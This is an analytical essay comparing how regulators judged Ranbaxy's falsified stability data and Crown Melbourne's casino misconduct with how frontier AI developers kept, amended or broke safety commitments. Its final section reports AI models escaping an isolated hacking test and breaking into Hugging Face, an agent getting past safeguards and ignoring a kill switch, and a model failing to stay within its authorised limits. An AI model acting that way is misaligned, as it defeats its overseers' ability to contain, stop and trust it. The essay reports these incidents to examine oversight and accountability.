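FDA inspectors visited the Paonta Sahib plant, in Himachal Pradesh, in February 2006 and found hundreds of drug samples in refrigerators. The samples came from stability tests, in which a company stores a drug at a set temperature and humidity and tests it at intervals, such as three, six, nine and twelve months, to learn how long it lasts. Cold slows the changes that the test is meant to detect. A laboratory might have an innocent reason to chill a sample that it could not test on time, but it would have to record how long the sample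 stayed cold. Ranbaxy's logbooks did not show which samples were in the refrigerators, for how long, or why.

In June 2006 the FDA sent a warning letter and said it would recommend against approving new drugs made at the plant. That August Ranbaxy sent corrected reports, which showed that it had given false dates for some tests. Staff had done them all on the same day or within a few days, not at the required intervals as reported. This probably explains the refrigerators, since a laboratory that tests several months' samples together has to store the early ones until then.

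Ranbaxy then audited its stability data with a hired consultant and sent the FDA the results in July 2007. The audit covered 171 test reports on samples that had been in the refrigerators. All had wrong dates, and the auditors found 122 cases of wrong test values. They also found 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in results in the company's pending applications, and another 1,676 errors in 15 approved applications.

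The corrections were unreliable as well. Ranbaxy submitted two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and they disagreed on some dates and results. One set recorded that samples had spent up to 116 days in cold storage, and the other did not. In another application, Ranbaxy said its corrections did not affect its earlier conclusions, but the corrected data showed too much of an impurity in one batch, where the original report had given a passing result.

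In its letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive on February 25, 2009, the FDA took most of these details from the company's own audit and corrections. The FDA (2009) also described a March 2008 inspection of another unit on the same site, where manufacturing records carried the signatures or initials of employees who had not been in the building on the dates shown. It concluded that there was a pattern and practice of untrue statements, and suspended scientific review of all applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib.

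### What happened to the drugs

The order covered one site, but it applied to every application in which Ranbaxy had used that site's data, including those for some drugs made in the United States. Applications based only on data from other Ranbaxy plants could go ahead. Like the nuclear commission, the FDA required a direct link, or nexus, but it looked at where the data came from instead of at the people involved.

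The letter did not withdraw the approved drugs. In its announcement, the FDA (2009) said it had no evidence that they fell short of their specifications, and it advised patients to keep taking them. Ranbaxy also cited the lack of evidence in its own statement that day. The FDA's position was consistent with its doubts about the records, because a drug can meet its specifications even if its records are false. The FDA had already barred imports of 30 generic drugs from Paonta Sahib and another plant, Dewas, in September 2008 because of manufacturing violations.

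The FDA had also mistakenly given tentative approval to Ranbaxy's versions of the heartburn drug Nexium and the antiviral valganciclovir in February and June 2008, while its warning about Paonta Sahib was still in force. Tentative approval means that only a patent or another company's exclusive rights prevent final approval. In November 2014 the FDA rescinded both approvals, admitting that the state of the factories should have ruled them out. Ranbaxy lost its claim to 180 days of exclusive generic sales of valganciclovir. The FDA was still reviewing Ranbaxy's other products and had approved its minocycline, an antibiotic, that September.

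In January 2012 the Justice Department filed a consent decree against Ranbaxy. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the decree required the company to undergo regular outside audits and to have an Office of Data Reliability check its data before submission. Ranbaxy also gave up any exclusivity it might have had for three pending drugs.

On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs from Paonta Sahib and Dewas, failing to file required reports and making material false statements to the FDA, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company agreed to pay $500 million, which the Department of Justice's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013)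 divides into $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims. Thakur's share was about $48.6 million, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

Ranbaxy's parent company said that the conduct was several years old and that current managers had cooperated. Events over the next few months weakened that argument. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists violations of the consent decree at two more Indian plants, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. Neither had been under the 2009 order, and the FDA stopped both from supplying the United States. Sun Pharma, another Indian company, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in 2015. The FDA let Mohali resume in 2017 but sent Sun another letter about non-compliance there in 2023.

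### Slow, rare and open to exceptions

The FDA has rarely used the policy. The *Application Integrity Policy List* named 11 firms in August 2026, five of them out of business, and recorded the removal of eight others since 2003. That makes at least 19 firms since 1991. The total may be higher, because the list omits firms that the FDA cleared before April 2003. The FDA has added only five firms since then.

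| Firm | Placed under the policy | Removed | Time under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products | December 2003 | September 2005 | under 2 years |
| PLUS Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | over 3 years |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | over 5 years |
| Ranbaxy (Paonta Sahib) | February 2009 | still listed in August 2026 | over 17 years |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10 years |

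The dates come from the FDA's list, except the first start date, which is from FDAnews' *Diagnostic Products Released from FDA's Application Integrity Policy* (2005).

Gibbs (2005), a lawyer writing in a medical device magazine, called the policy powerful but still relatively unknown, and pointed out that it was catching device makers although generic drug companies had committed the original misdeeds. In 1991 a commenter asked the FDA for a timetable for reinspections, so that companies would quickly learn whether their corrections were acceptable. The FDA declined because the timing would depend on its own priorities and on how quickly the company responded. Four of the five firms in the table spent more than three years under the policy, though the list does not show how much of that time was due to the FDA and how much to the companies.

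The FDA was slow to act against Ranbaxy, too. Its order came three years after the discovery of the refrigerators and more than 18 months after the company's own audit. The FDA spent some of that time checking the corrections, and the checks proved necessary. But by the summer of 2007 the agency had the audit, which listed thousands of errors, and it could have suspended the review then without proving intent to deceive.

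Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, called the order an unusual step. Such orders are unusual partly because the FDA tells staff to handle a problem in a single application through ordinary review. The agency can also block a company's drugs with less work by using warning letters and import bans. A lack of fraud is a less likely explanation. Citeline's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud* quotes Thomas Cosgrove, who ran the FDA's manufacturing quality office, on a "revival" of data fraud as companies raced to be first with copies of drugs coming off patent.

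Commenters also worried about patients who depend on a drug that only one company makes. The FDA replied that it could keep reviewing important new treatments, such as AIDS drugs, while it checked their data. Its staff instructions allow exceptions for medically necessary drugs and for drugs that other firms cannot supply enough of. The Ranbaxy letter included a similar exception. A dishonest maker of a scarce drug therefore gets easier treatment than a dishonest maker of a common one, but without the exceptions patients would suffer for the company's conduct. The policy is also less likely to cause a shortage than an import ban, because it holds up new approvals and leaves existing drugs on sale unless the FDA moves to withdraw them.

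The FDA had a weaker answer to the complaint that the policy gives a company no reason to report fraud the agency is unlikely to find. It agreed that incentives to confess were important but said they belonged in its penalties policy. A company that confesses must still replace a fraudulent application with a new one, although cooperating may help it regain credibility.

### Checking the company's evidence again

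The FDA could test tablets on sale, but it could not repeat a study that Ranbaxy had begun years earlier. A new stability study takes months or years, and the agency had admitted in 1991 that it had limited resources even for audits. When a regulator cannot repeat a company's tests, proven dishonesty makes every result the company reports weaker evidence, whether it concerns a tablet's shelf life or, in a future licensing system, an AI model's behavior.

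The FDA set aside all the data from Paonta Sahib and offered to accept again whatever an audit could confirm, rather than estimating how far to discount each result. This is easier to defend than guessing the probability that a given report is false, but it delays sound applications until someone has checked them. An audit also depends on the records behind it, and some of those at Paonta Sahib were false. Inspectors learned about the refrigerators by visiting the plant.

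## Why Crown Melbourne was found unsuitable and kept its license

The FDA could hold up Ranbaxy's applications without much harm to patients, because other companies usually made the same drugs. The Australian state of Victoria had no such substitute for Crown Melbourne, the only company with a license to run a casino there. In 2021 an official inquiry concluded that the company had behaved disgracefully for over a decade and was unfit to hold the license, but advised the state not to cancel it immediately. The state gave the company two years under an outside supervisor, after which the license would end automatically unless Crown had convinced the regulator that it had reformed. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.)

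### Who may run a casino

Xavier Connor, who led a state inquiry into casinos in 1983, advised against legalizing them. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *History of gambling regulation in Victoria* quotes him as adding that if Victoria went ahead anyway, one indispensable requirement was "a proprietor of integrity and ability". The main fear at the time was that criminals would infiltrate casinos.

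Under the Casino Control Act 1991, the regulator can license a casino operator only if the company and its associates are "suitable". The Act does not define the word, but it lists what the regulator must consider. The applicant must be of good repute, considering its character, honesty and integrity, and must have business ability, adequate finances and associates of good repute. Finances matter partly because an operator under financial stress might cheat its customers or borrow from criminals.

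The regulator can cancel a license if the operator stops being suitable or the license is no longer in the public interest. The Act defines the public interest narrowly, as public confidence in the "credibility, integrity and stability of casino operations".

*Suitability and the public interest*, from the 2021 royal commission, set out six norms for judging a company that already held a casino license. The company must obey the law, act honestly, deter illegal and immoral behavior, not exploit gamblers, work to reduce gambling harm, and cooperate candidly with the regulator and the government. A company that had broken most of these norms was unsuitable. Because all six concern the running of a casino, the commission did not face the problem of nexus that the FCC had with Michael Rice's crimes.

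### What the inquiry found

The first findings against Crown came from New South Wales, where a related company was due to run a casino in Sydney. Patricia Bergin, who led that state's inquiry, reported in February 2021 that criminals had laundered millions of dollars through a bank account of a Crown Melbourne subsidiary. Crown had also let junket operators, who bring in high-spending gamblers, work at the casino despite their links to organized crime. Later that month, Victoria set up its own royal commission, led by the former judge Ray Finkelstein.

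Its findings, which the royal commission's *Overview* summarizes, went much further. In October 2016 Chinese authorities arrested 19 Crown employees for illegally promoting gambling, and 16 of them went to prison. Executives had known of warnings about a crackdown but did nothing to protect the employees. They then let staff in four other Asian countries continue similar work because they thought charges were unlikely, although it probably broke local laws too.

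Between 2012 and 2016, Crown also helped wealthy Chinese customers evade their country's currency controls. The customers transferred up to $160 million, supposedly for hotel services but really for gambling. A Victorian police officer told the inquiry that money laundering happened at the casino every day and described people arriving with cash in plastic bags.

From 2011 Crown reduced its casino tax with deductions that its own lawyers had said were not, or probably not, allowed, and it hid their true nature from the regulator. It had repaid over $61.5 million in tax and interest by the time Finkelstein reported. Crown claimed to have the world's best approach to problem gambling, but its staff encouraged vulnerable customers to keep playing beyond their means.

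When the regulator investigated, Crown gave it false or misleading information, caused delays, blacked out parts of documents unnecessarily and misused the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Crown's obstruction left an investigation of the China arrests incomplete when the regulator finished its 2018 review of the company's suitability. Victorian Nationals (2024), a statement from the state's opposition, argued that only investigations in other states had exposed Crown. The statement is partisan and understates what Finkelstein added, but Bergin's inquiry did come first.

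Finkelstein concluded that Crown had misbehaved mainly because it put profit ahead of everything else and its executives decided whether to break a rule by estimating the chance of getting caught. Company lawyers prepared arguments in case the company was caught. This attitude is especially damaging in a licensee, because a company that obeys only the rules it expects officials to enforce will look good wherever inspectors look, and they can learn little from that about the rest of its business.

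Some directors said nobody had told them about the misconduct. The inquiry replied that it was unacceptable for a board not to know about so much wrongdoing for so long. This is close to the nuclear commission's abdication rule. Crown also argued that it had new directors and managers and could be trusted to finish its reforms. Finkelstein accepted that the new people were honest and capable. But he wrote that the law required a licensee to be suitable now, and the reforms had barely begun.

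### Why the state did not cancel the license

Connor had anticipated this problem in 1983. Witnesses told him that cancelling a casino license would hurt tourism, employment and the state's economy. He worried that the power to cancel would be weaker than it looked, but he still recommended it.

During the hearings, lawyers for Crown's directors wrote to the responsible minister that losing the license would put Crown in default on its loans and could threaten more than 11,000 jobs. They concluded, "It is not in the public interest for Crown to fail." In the royal commission's *The path to suitability*, Finkelstein called the letter "chutzpah", since Crown had brought the danger on itself. He also thought the danger was exaggerated, because the casino was lucrative, so somebody would buy it, and because the letter gave no information about talks with lenders.

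He did accept that if the license was cancelled, the casino would probably close for a while, and that the hotels, restaurants and theaters around it would suffer in an economy the pandemic had already weakened.

Crown was hard to replace partly because Victoria's law had never properly provided for replacing it. If the regulator cancelled the license, it could appoint a temporary manager, who had to run the casino in the manager's own name and so had to take over contracts with employees and suppliers. Lenders with claims on the gaming equipment could seize it, and the manager had no power to sell it to the next operator. The royal commission's *The powers of the regulator* called the scheme "most likely unworkable".

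Finkelstein also had to decide whether a company could recover its good character. He looked to an English case about three Knightsbridge gaming clubs whose owners sold them after the licensing authority cancelled the licenses. The Court of Appeal held that judges had to consider whether the clubs had reformed under new owners, but added that some misconduct is too flagrant for any restructuring to restore public confidence. If owners could run a club disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell it with its license intact, cancellation would be a much weaker deterrent.

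Bergin thought a company could restore its character by removing the wrongdoers, provided they kept no influence. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argued that a company's systems and habits also reveal its state of mind, so new managers may not be enough. Finkelstein agreed with Bant. Like the nuclear commission at Three Mile Island, he wanted new directors and officers, but he also wanted repaired systems, a changed culture, new ownership and evidence that the company understood what had gone wrong.

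Crown did not yet meet those conditions. Counsel assisting the inquiry, the lawyers who present its evidence, had argued that it was not in the public interest for Crown to keep the license (Musgrave, 2021, *'Nothing short of complete, holistic, bottom up and down reform is required'*). Finkelstein conceded that there was no correct view. He wrote that an expensive reform program, led by capable people and "likely to succeed", tipped the balance toward letting Crown keep it. But elsewhere in the report he wrote that the program might or might not succeed and that Crown had not begun it voluntarily. Given that uncertainty, it is easier to defend giving Crown a trial than predicting that the program would succeed.

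### The special manager and the reversed default

Finkelstein wrote that leaving an unsuitable operator in charge of a casino was against the public interest. He therefore proposed a special manager to oversee Crown Melbourne for two years while the company continued to run the casino.

Under his proposal, the special manager would have a director's rights except a vote, but could order the board to act, or not to act, if it believed this was in the casino's interests or necessary to obey the law. Disobeying an order would be an offense even if unintentional. The special manager could inspect all the company's records, including confidential legal advice, which Crown had used to obstruct the regulator. Crown would pay the cost.

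At the end of the two years, the special manager would report to the regulator, which would have 90 days to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable and that the license was in the public interest. If the regulator was not clearly satisfied, or missed the deadline, the license would be cancelled automatically. Parliament created the special manager in late 2021 and wrote that rule into the Act.

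This reverses the usual default, in which a regulator has to build a case for taking a license away and defend it in court while the company keeps operating. RKO kept its Los Angeles station for 23 years that way. Under the Victorian rule, Crown would lose its license through delay, or if the regulator remained unsure whether the reforms were real.

The United Workers Union's *Outcome of Crown Royal Commission* told casino staff that Crown would have to show why it should keep the license, and that their immediate job security was not affected. The Edge Singapore reported that Crown's shares rose 11 percent when the government announced the plan.

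### Fines and new owners

Under the old law, the regulator could fine a casino operator no more than $1 million in a disciplinary case. Finkelstein recommended raising the maximum to at least $10 million, and Parliament set it at $100 million, according to *Crown Casino*, a summary by the regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission. The regulator and the Federal Court then penalized Crown for much of what the inquiries had exposed.

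| Conduct | Imposed by | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising gambling money as hotel charges | Regulator | $80 million |
| Letting customers gamble for too long and in prohibited ways | Regulator | $120 million |
| Unsafe practices with customers' checks | Regulator | $30 million |
| Underpaying casino tax | Regulator | $20 million |
| Failures to guard against money laundering, in Melbourne and Perth | Federal Court | $450 million |

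The investment firm Blackstone bought Crown Melbourne's parent company, Crown Resorts. The regulator approved the purchase on condition that Blackstone not interfere with Crown Melbourne's managers. Four of the new board's six directors were independent, and an independent majority became a condition of the license. Both inquiries had criticized the influence of James Packer, the former executive chairman of Crown Resorts, and his company. Packer and his company gave up their entire interest in Crown.

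The old owners' departure removed one cause of the trouble, but it also raised the Knightsbridge court's worry about people who profit from a badly run casino and then sell it. Packer's company owned 37 percent of Crown Resorts when Finkelstein reported, so it also gained when the share price rose. The FCC at least made RKO give up about a third of the price of its Los Angeles station. Crown's former shareholders may have paid for some of the misconduct indirectly, since a buyer that expects large fines will offer less.

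### Suitable again

The regulator, the VGCCC, decided on March 13, 2024, that Crown Melbourne was suitable, and announced its decision two weeks later. Its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) interpreted "clearly satisfied" as requiring "a state of actual persuasion". The regulator relied heavily on the special manager, who had found no evidence of the serious and systemic failures that the royal commission described.

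Some of the strongest evidence concerned gamblers. Since December 2023, Australian residents had needed a card and a preset limit to play the casino's gaming machines, and Crown committed an offense if it let them play otherwise. Identity checks and cash controls also made money laundering harder. Junkets were illegal, and Crown had closed the bank account that criminals had used. When the regulator asked, other agencies and police forces around Australia said they were not investigating anything relevant to Crown's suitability.

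Crown's candor had taken longer to improve. The regulator said Crown's response to disciplinary action just after the royal commission "did not indicate a suitable entity". Later, Crown supported its arguments with evidence, reported its own breaches, and paid its fines and the costs of its supervision.

The regulator had some concerns about Crown's finances. Crown's auditors would certify that the company could stay in business only because related companies had promised in writing to support it, and the regulator was unsure that it could enforce those promises. It ordered Crown to hire independent experts and eventually accepted that Crown was viable, noting that the new owner had invested billions and that Crown had paid every penalty. It also thought the promises would probably be kept "in the ordinary course of business". This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because such promises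 matter most when a company is in trouble.

Two years of good conduct under a supervisor who could overrule the board is also limited evidence of character. Bergin had said that a suitable person keeps to high standards under pressure. Between 2022 and 2024, however, the pressure on Crown was to behave well, because it could have lost its license for misconduct. The regulator partly allowed for this by ordering Crown to keep reporting on its reforms. The regulator's chair, Fran Thorn, said that Crown's continuing suitability would depend on how it responded to operational failures, according to Reuters' *Blackstone-owned Crown Resorts found fit to hold Melbourne casino license* (2024).

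### Can an indispensable licensee be disqualified?

One objection is that Crown kept its license because it was too important to lose it. If so, the suitability test binds only companies the state can do without, and a licensee can protect itself by employing more people and borrowing more money.

The Star group, which ran Sydney's other large casino and two in Queensland, was treated similarly. Queensland's attorney-general found Star companies unsuitable because they were not of good repute, according to IMGL (2023), an association of gaming lawyers. She suspended both Queensland licenses for 90 days but deferred the start until December 2023 to give the group time to reform. She also appointed Nicholas Weeks, already the manager of the Sydney casino, as special manager.

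The reversed default answers part of the objection. It prevents a company from surviving through delay, and it spares officials from having to prove that a half-reformed company will offend again. Victoria's version was also harder to relax than a suspension date set by a minister, because it was in an Act of Parliament. But closing the casino in 2024 would still have caused workers, suppliers and lenders much the same losses as in 2021. The regulator had sole discretion over whether it was satisfied, and an official who dreaded closing the casino could have been more easily persuaded by the evidence. The narrow definition of the public interest did little to prevent this, because the regulator read it as including tourism and economic development.

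Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the regulator would have let the license lapse. Crown's conduct improved while that threat was in place, but it also had new owners and directors and risked far larger fines.

The threat was more believable because the regulator had prepared to carry it out. Although Finkelstein expected the reforms to work, the regulator began planning, at Crown's expense, for another company to take over the casino in case they failed. Parliament also rewrote the law on temporary managers and limited what lenders and other third parties could do while a manager was in charge.

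## Which safety commitments AI developers kept, changed or broke

The royal commission on Crown could demand company records and question executives. Nobody with such powers has yet reported on a frontier AI developer. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and sued it in November, but no court has tested his claims. For now, the best way to judge these companies is to compare their promises with their actions.

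The table lists ten promises that developers have made since 2023. They are not a fair sample, because a safety report that comes out on time gets little press coverage and outsiders know most about the promises that went wrong. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often developers keep their word.

AI companies have to revise their safety policies because the technology moves so fast. A change is usually harmless if it is announced long before the rule would have stopped the company from doing anything, but more suspicious if it comes just as the rule is about to constrain the company. Even then, the change may be honest.

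| Promise | Made | What happened | Developer's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment | July 2023 | Disbanded the team in May 2024 | Spread the work across other teams | Broken, on the available evidence |
| Anthropic: pause training if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Made the pause depend on competitors in February 2026 | Stopping alone would help less careful rivals | Amended, possibly when about to bind |
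| Google: be open about how it carries out its safety policy | May 2024 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before its safety report | The release was experimental | Disputed |
| Z.ai: publish a safety framework | May 2024 | Had none by June 2026 | Follows government rules | Broken |
| Google DeepMind: apply safeguards at set danger levels | May 2024 | Added new kinds of danger in 2025 | Wider coverage | Amended openly before it applied |
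| xAI: finish its draft framework in three months | February 2025 | Finished it in six | Said little about the delay | Broken, then done late |
| OpenAI: no "High" model released without safeguards | April 2025 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Critics misread the rule | Disputed, then kept |
| OpenAI: safeguards during development of "Critical" models | April 2025 | Models escaped from a test in July 2026, and training pauses followed | It has since strengthened its controls | Disputed |
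| OpenAI: give each new model a risk tier | May 2026 | Published no tiers for its next three releases | "Confident" that it complies | Disputed |
| Anthropic: let in outside evaluators | September 2026 | Outside researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff | Wants the law to require it of everyone | Kept so far |

### Broken promises and missed deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This was more specific than most safety commitments, but OpenAI never published figures on how much computing power the team used, so outsiders could not check whether it kept its promise.

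The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and press reports citing unnamed people said it had never received the promised share. These accounts come from people who had fallen out with the company or would not give their names, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the figures. The four years do not run out until 2027, but that would be a weak defense, since OpenAI has disbanded the team that the computing power was for.

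The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time, but it covered only future models. xAI promised a finished version within three months and took until August 2025.

The delay probably did little harm, and xAI has now kept its promise to publish a framework. The greater concern is that the framework commits xAI to very little. According to METR, the document sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, expert reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

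Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The index found that Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026 and relied on the government's rules instead. Chinese regulation may well constrain Z.ai more than a voluntary framework would, but it doesn't fulfill the company's promise to publish one.

Google's case is less clear. The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they put their frameworks into practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety tests some weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental, and the Seoul text does not specify whether such releases count. But the public was already using the model during those weeks, when a safety report would have been useful.

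### Rewriting a promise as it comes due

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing if a competitor were close behind. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

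Companies are hardest to judge when they amend a promise just before it would apply, because an honest company and an evasive one would often do so at the same moment and give the same reasons. A company learns most about whether its rule makes sense when a real model approaches the limit. It may then discover that the tests are ambiguous or that the threshold is in the wrong place, but it also learns what it would give up by obeying the rule.

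Anthropic was probably training or testing a model called Mythos when it rewrote its policy, which makes the timing suggestive. In early April 2026, about six weeks after the change, it released Mythos only to a small number of trusted organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. But nothing public shows that the old policy would have required a pause, and Anthropic held the model back even without such a requirement.

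One way to test a company's reason for changing a promise is to ask whether that reason already applied when the company made the promise. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that they might not stop. Anthropic can answer that in 2023 there was a fair chance that other developers or governments would adopt similar rules, and that by 2026 they had not. That is plausible, but it means the original pledge depended on a condition Anthropic had not stated.

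Internal company records would be better evidence, but only somebody with the power to demand them could see them. They would show who proposed the amendment, when, and which test results those people had seen. A company that drafted the change six months before the model existed would be in a much stronger position than one that drafted it the week after a bad result.

The reviewers for the safety index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. By METR's count, all four still had conditions for halting development in December 2025. Meta's policy, for example, had committed it to "stop development" of a model with critical risks that it could not reduce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI regulation, claims more broadly that each of the three leading developers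 has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years.

Google DeepMind has made its safety framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. It extended the framework to cover models that manipulate people and models that resist their developers' control. Reviewers praised this extension but urged the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses.

### California makes companies follow their own rules

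Until January 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) then made following the framework a legal duty, although the company still decides what goes in it.

The law also requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new model, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The fine of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and the damage to its reputation from an official finding would probably matter more.

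SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a fine for breaking a rule in its framework by changing the rule first and explaining why.

The first prominent dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. This was the cautious choice, because the label obliged OpenAI to add safeguards.

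The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out one set of the safeguards its framework required at that level, the ones meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

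This dispute resembles an amendment, but OpenAI changed its interpretation of the rule, not the text. Reinterpreting a rule is harder to detect than amending it, because nobody has to publish a new version. OpenAI's interpretation may be what its staff intended all along. But a company that writes a rule, interprets it and judges its own compliance tends to resolve doubts in its own favor. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the interpretation if OpenAI had published it before the model was ready.

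The second dispute is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four risks and assign each risk a tier from one to three: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

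OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately, which a regulator could quickly check by asking to see them. In that case, the question would be whether its framework required it to publish them.

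OpenAI has also changed its position on state AI regulation. In 2025 it warned Governor Newsom about the cost of fragmented state rules. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company supported SB 53 and wanted the state to strengthen it. OpenAI asked for explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing for signs of attempts to get around security controls. It deserves some credit for seeking stricter rules on itself, but it did so a month after a failure of exactly this kind, and the new duties would also bind its competitors.

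California's lawsuit against OpenAI stems from a failure in July, when OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. His complaint also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports on what went wrong.

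If Bonta can prove deception, it would reflect worse on OpenAI's character than any missed deadline, because a company can break a promise through incompetence, but selling a product on safety claims that managers know to be false is dishonest. OpenAI's rule on developing "Critical" models is also relevant, but OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply in July, because it first placed a model at that level, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

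### Pauses and delays in 2026

Keeping a promise reveals little about a developer if it requires no sacrifice. In three episodes in 2026, developers had to choose whether to give up time or revenue for safety.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some of its work on frontier models. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it paused training again after an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got past several safeguards. The agent also failed to respond when staff used a "kill switch", according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

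OpenAI gave something up by making these pauses, but it was repairing a failure, and as in the South Texas case, the repairs do not settle how bad the original conduct was. The pauses show that OpenAI's managers will stop when a danger has become obvious, but they are weaker evidence of what the managers do when only their own staff can see the danger.

The second episode is better evidence on that point. On September 28 the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to hold it back. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, and another escape would have been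 disastrous for it, so it also had a self-interested reason to be cautious.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

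Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees onto safety and security work, including some senior technical leaders, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Taking skilled people off other work is harder to fake than a statement of concern. But both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready to start training in November anyway.

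After Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February, its policy no longer required it to stop while competitors were close, but it stopped briefly anyway. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed slowing down, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Anthropic has now slowed down a little on its own. The delay counts in favor of its managers' character, but it does not replace the old rule, because a company that delays by choice can also choose not to. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but nobody outside the company could tell when that condition had been met.

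Anthropic has also started to keep Amodei's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, though it was unflattering for a company calling for a slowdown.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him as saying that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Lobbying does not break a commitment, and companies are entitled to oppose a badly drafted law. But Amodei has now said that passing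 strong legislation will be one of his top priorities, and outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise too.

### Two attempts to score compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on eight promises that they began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do.

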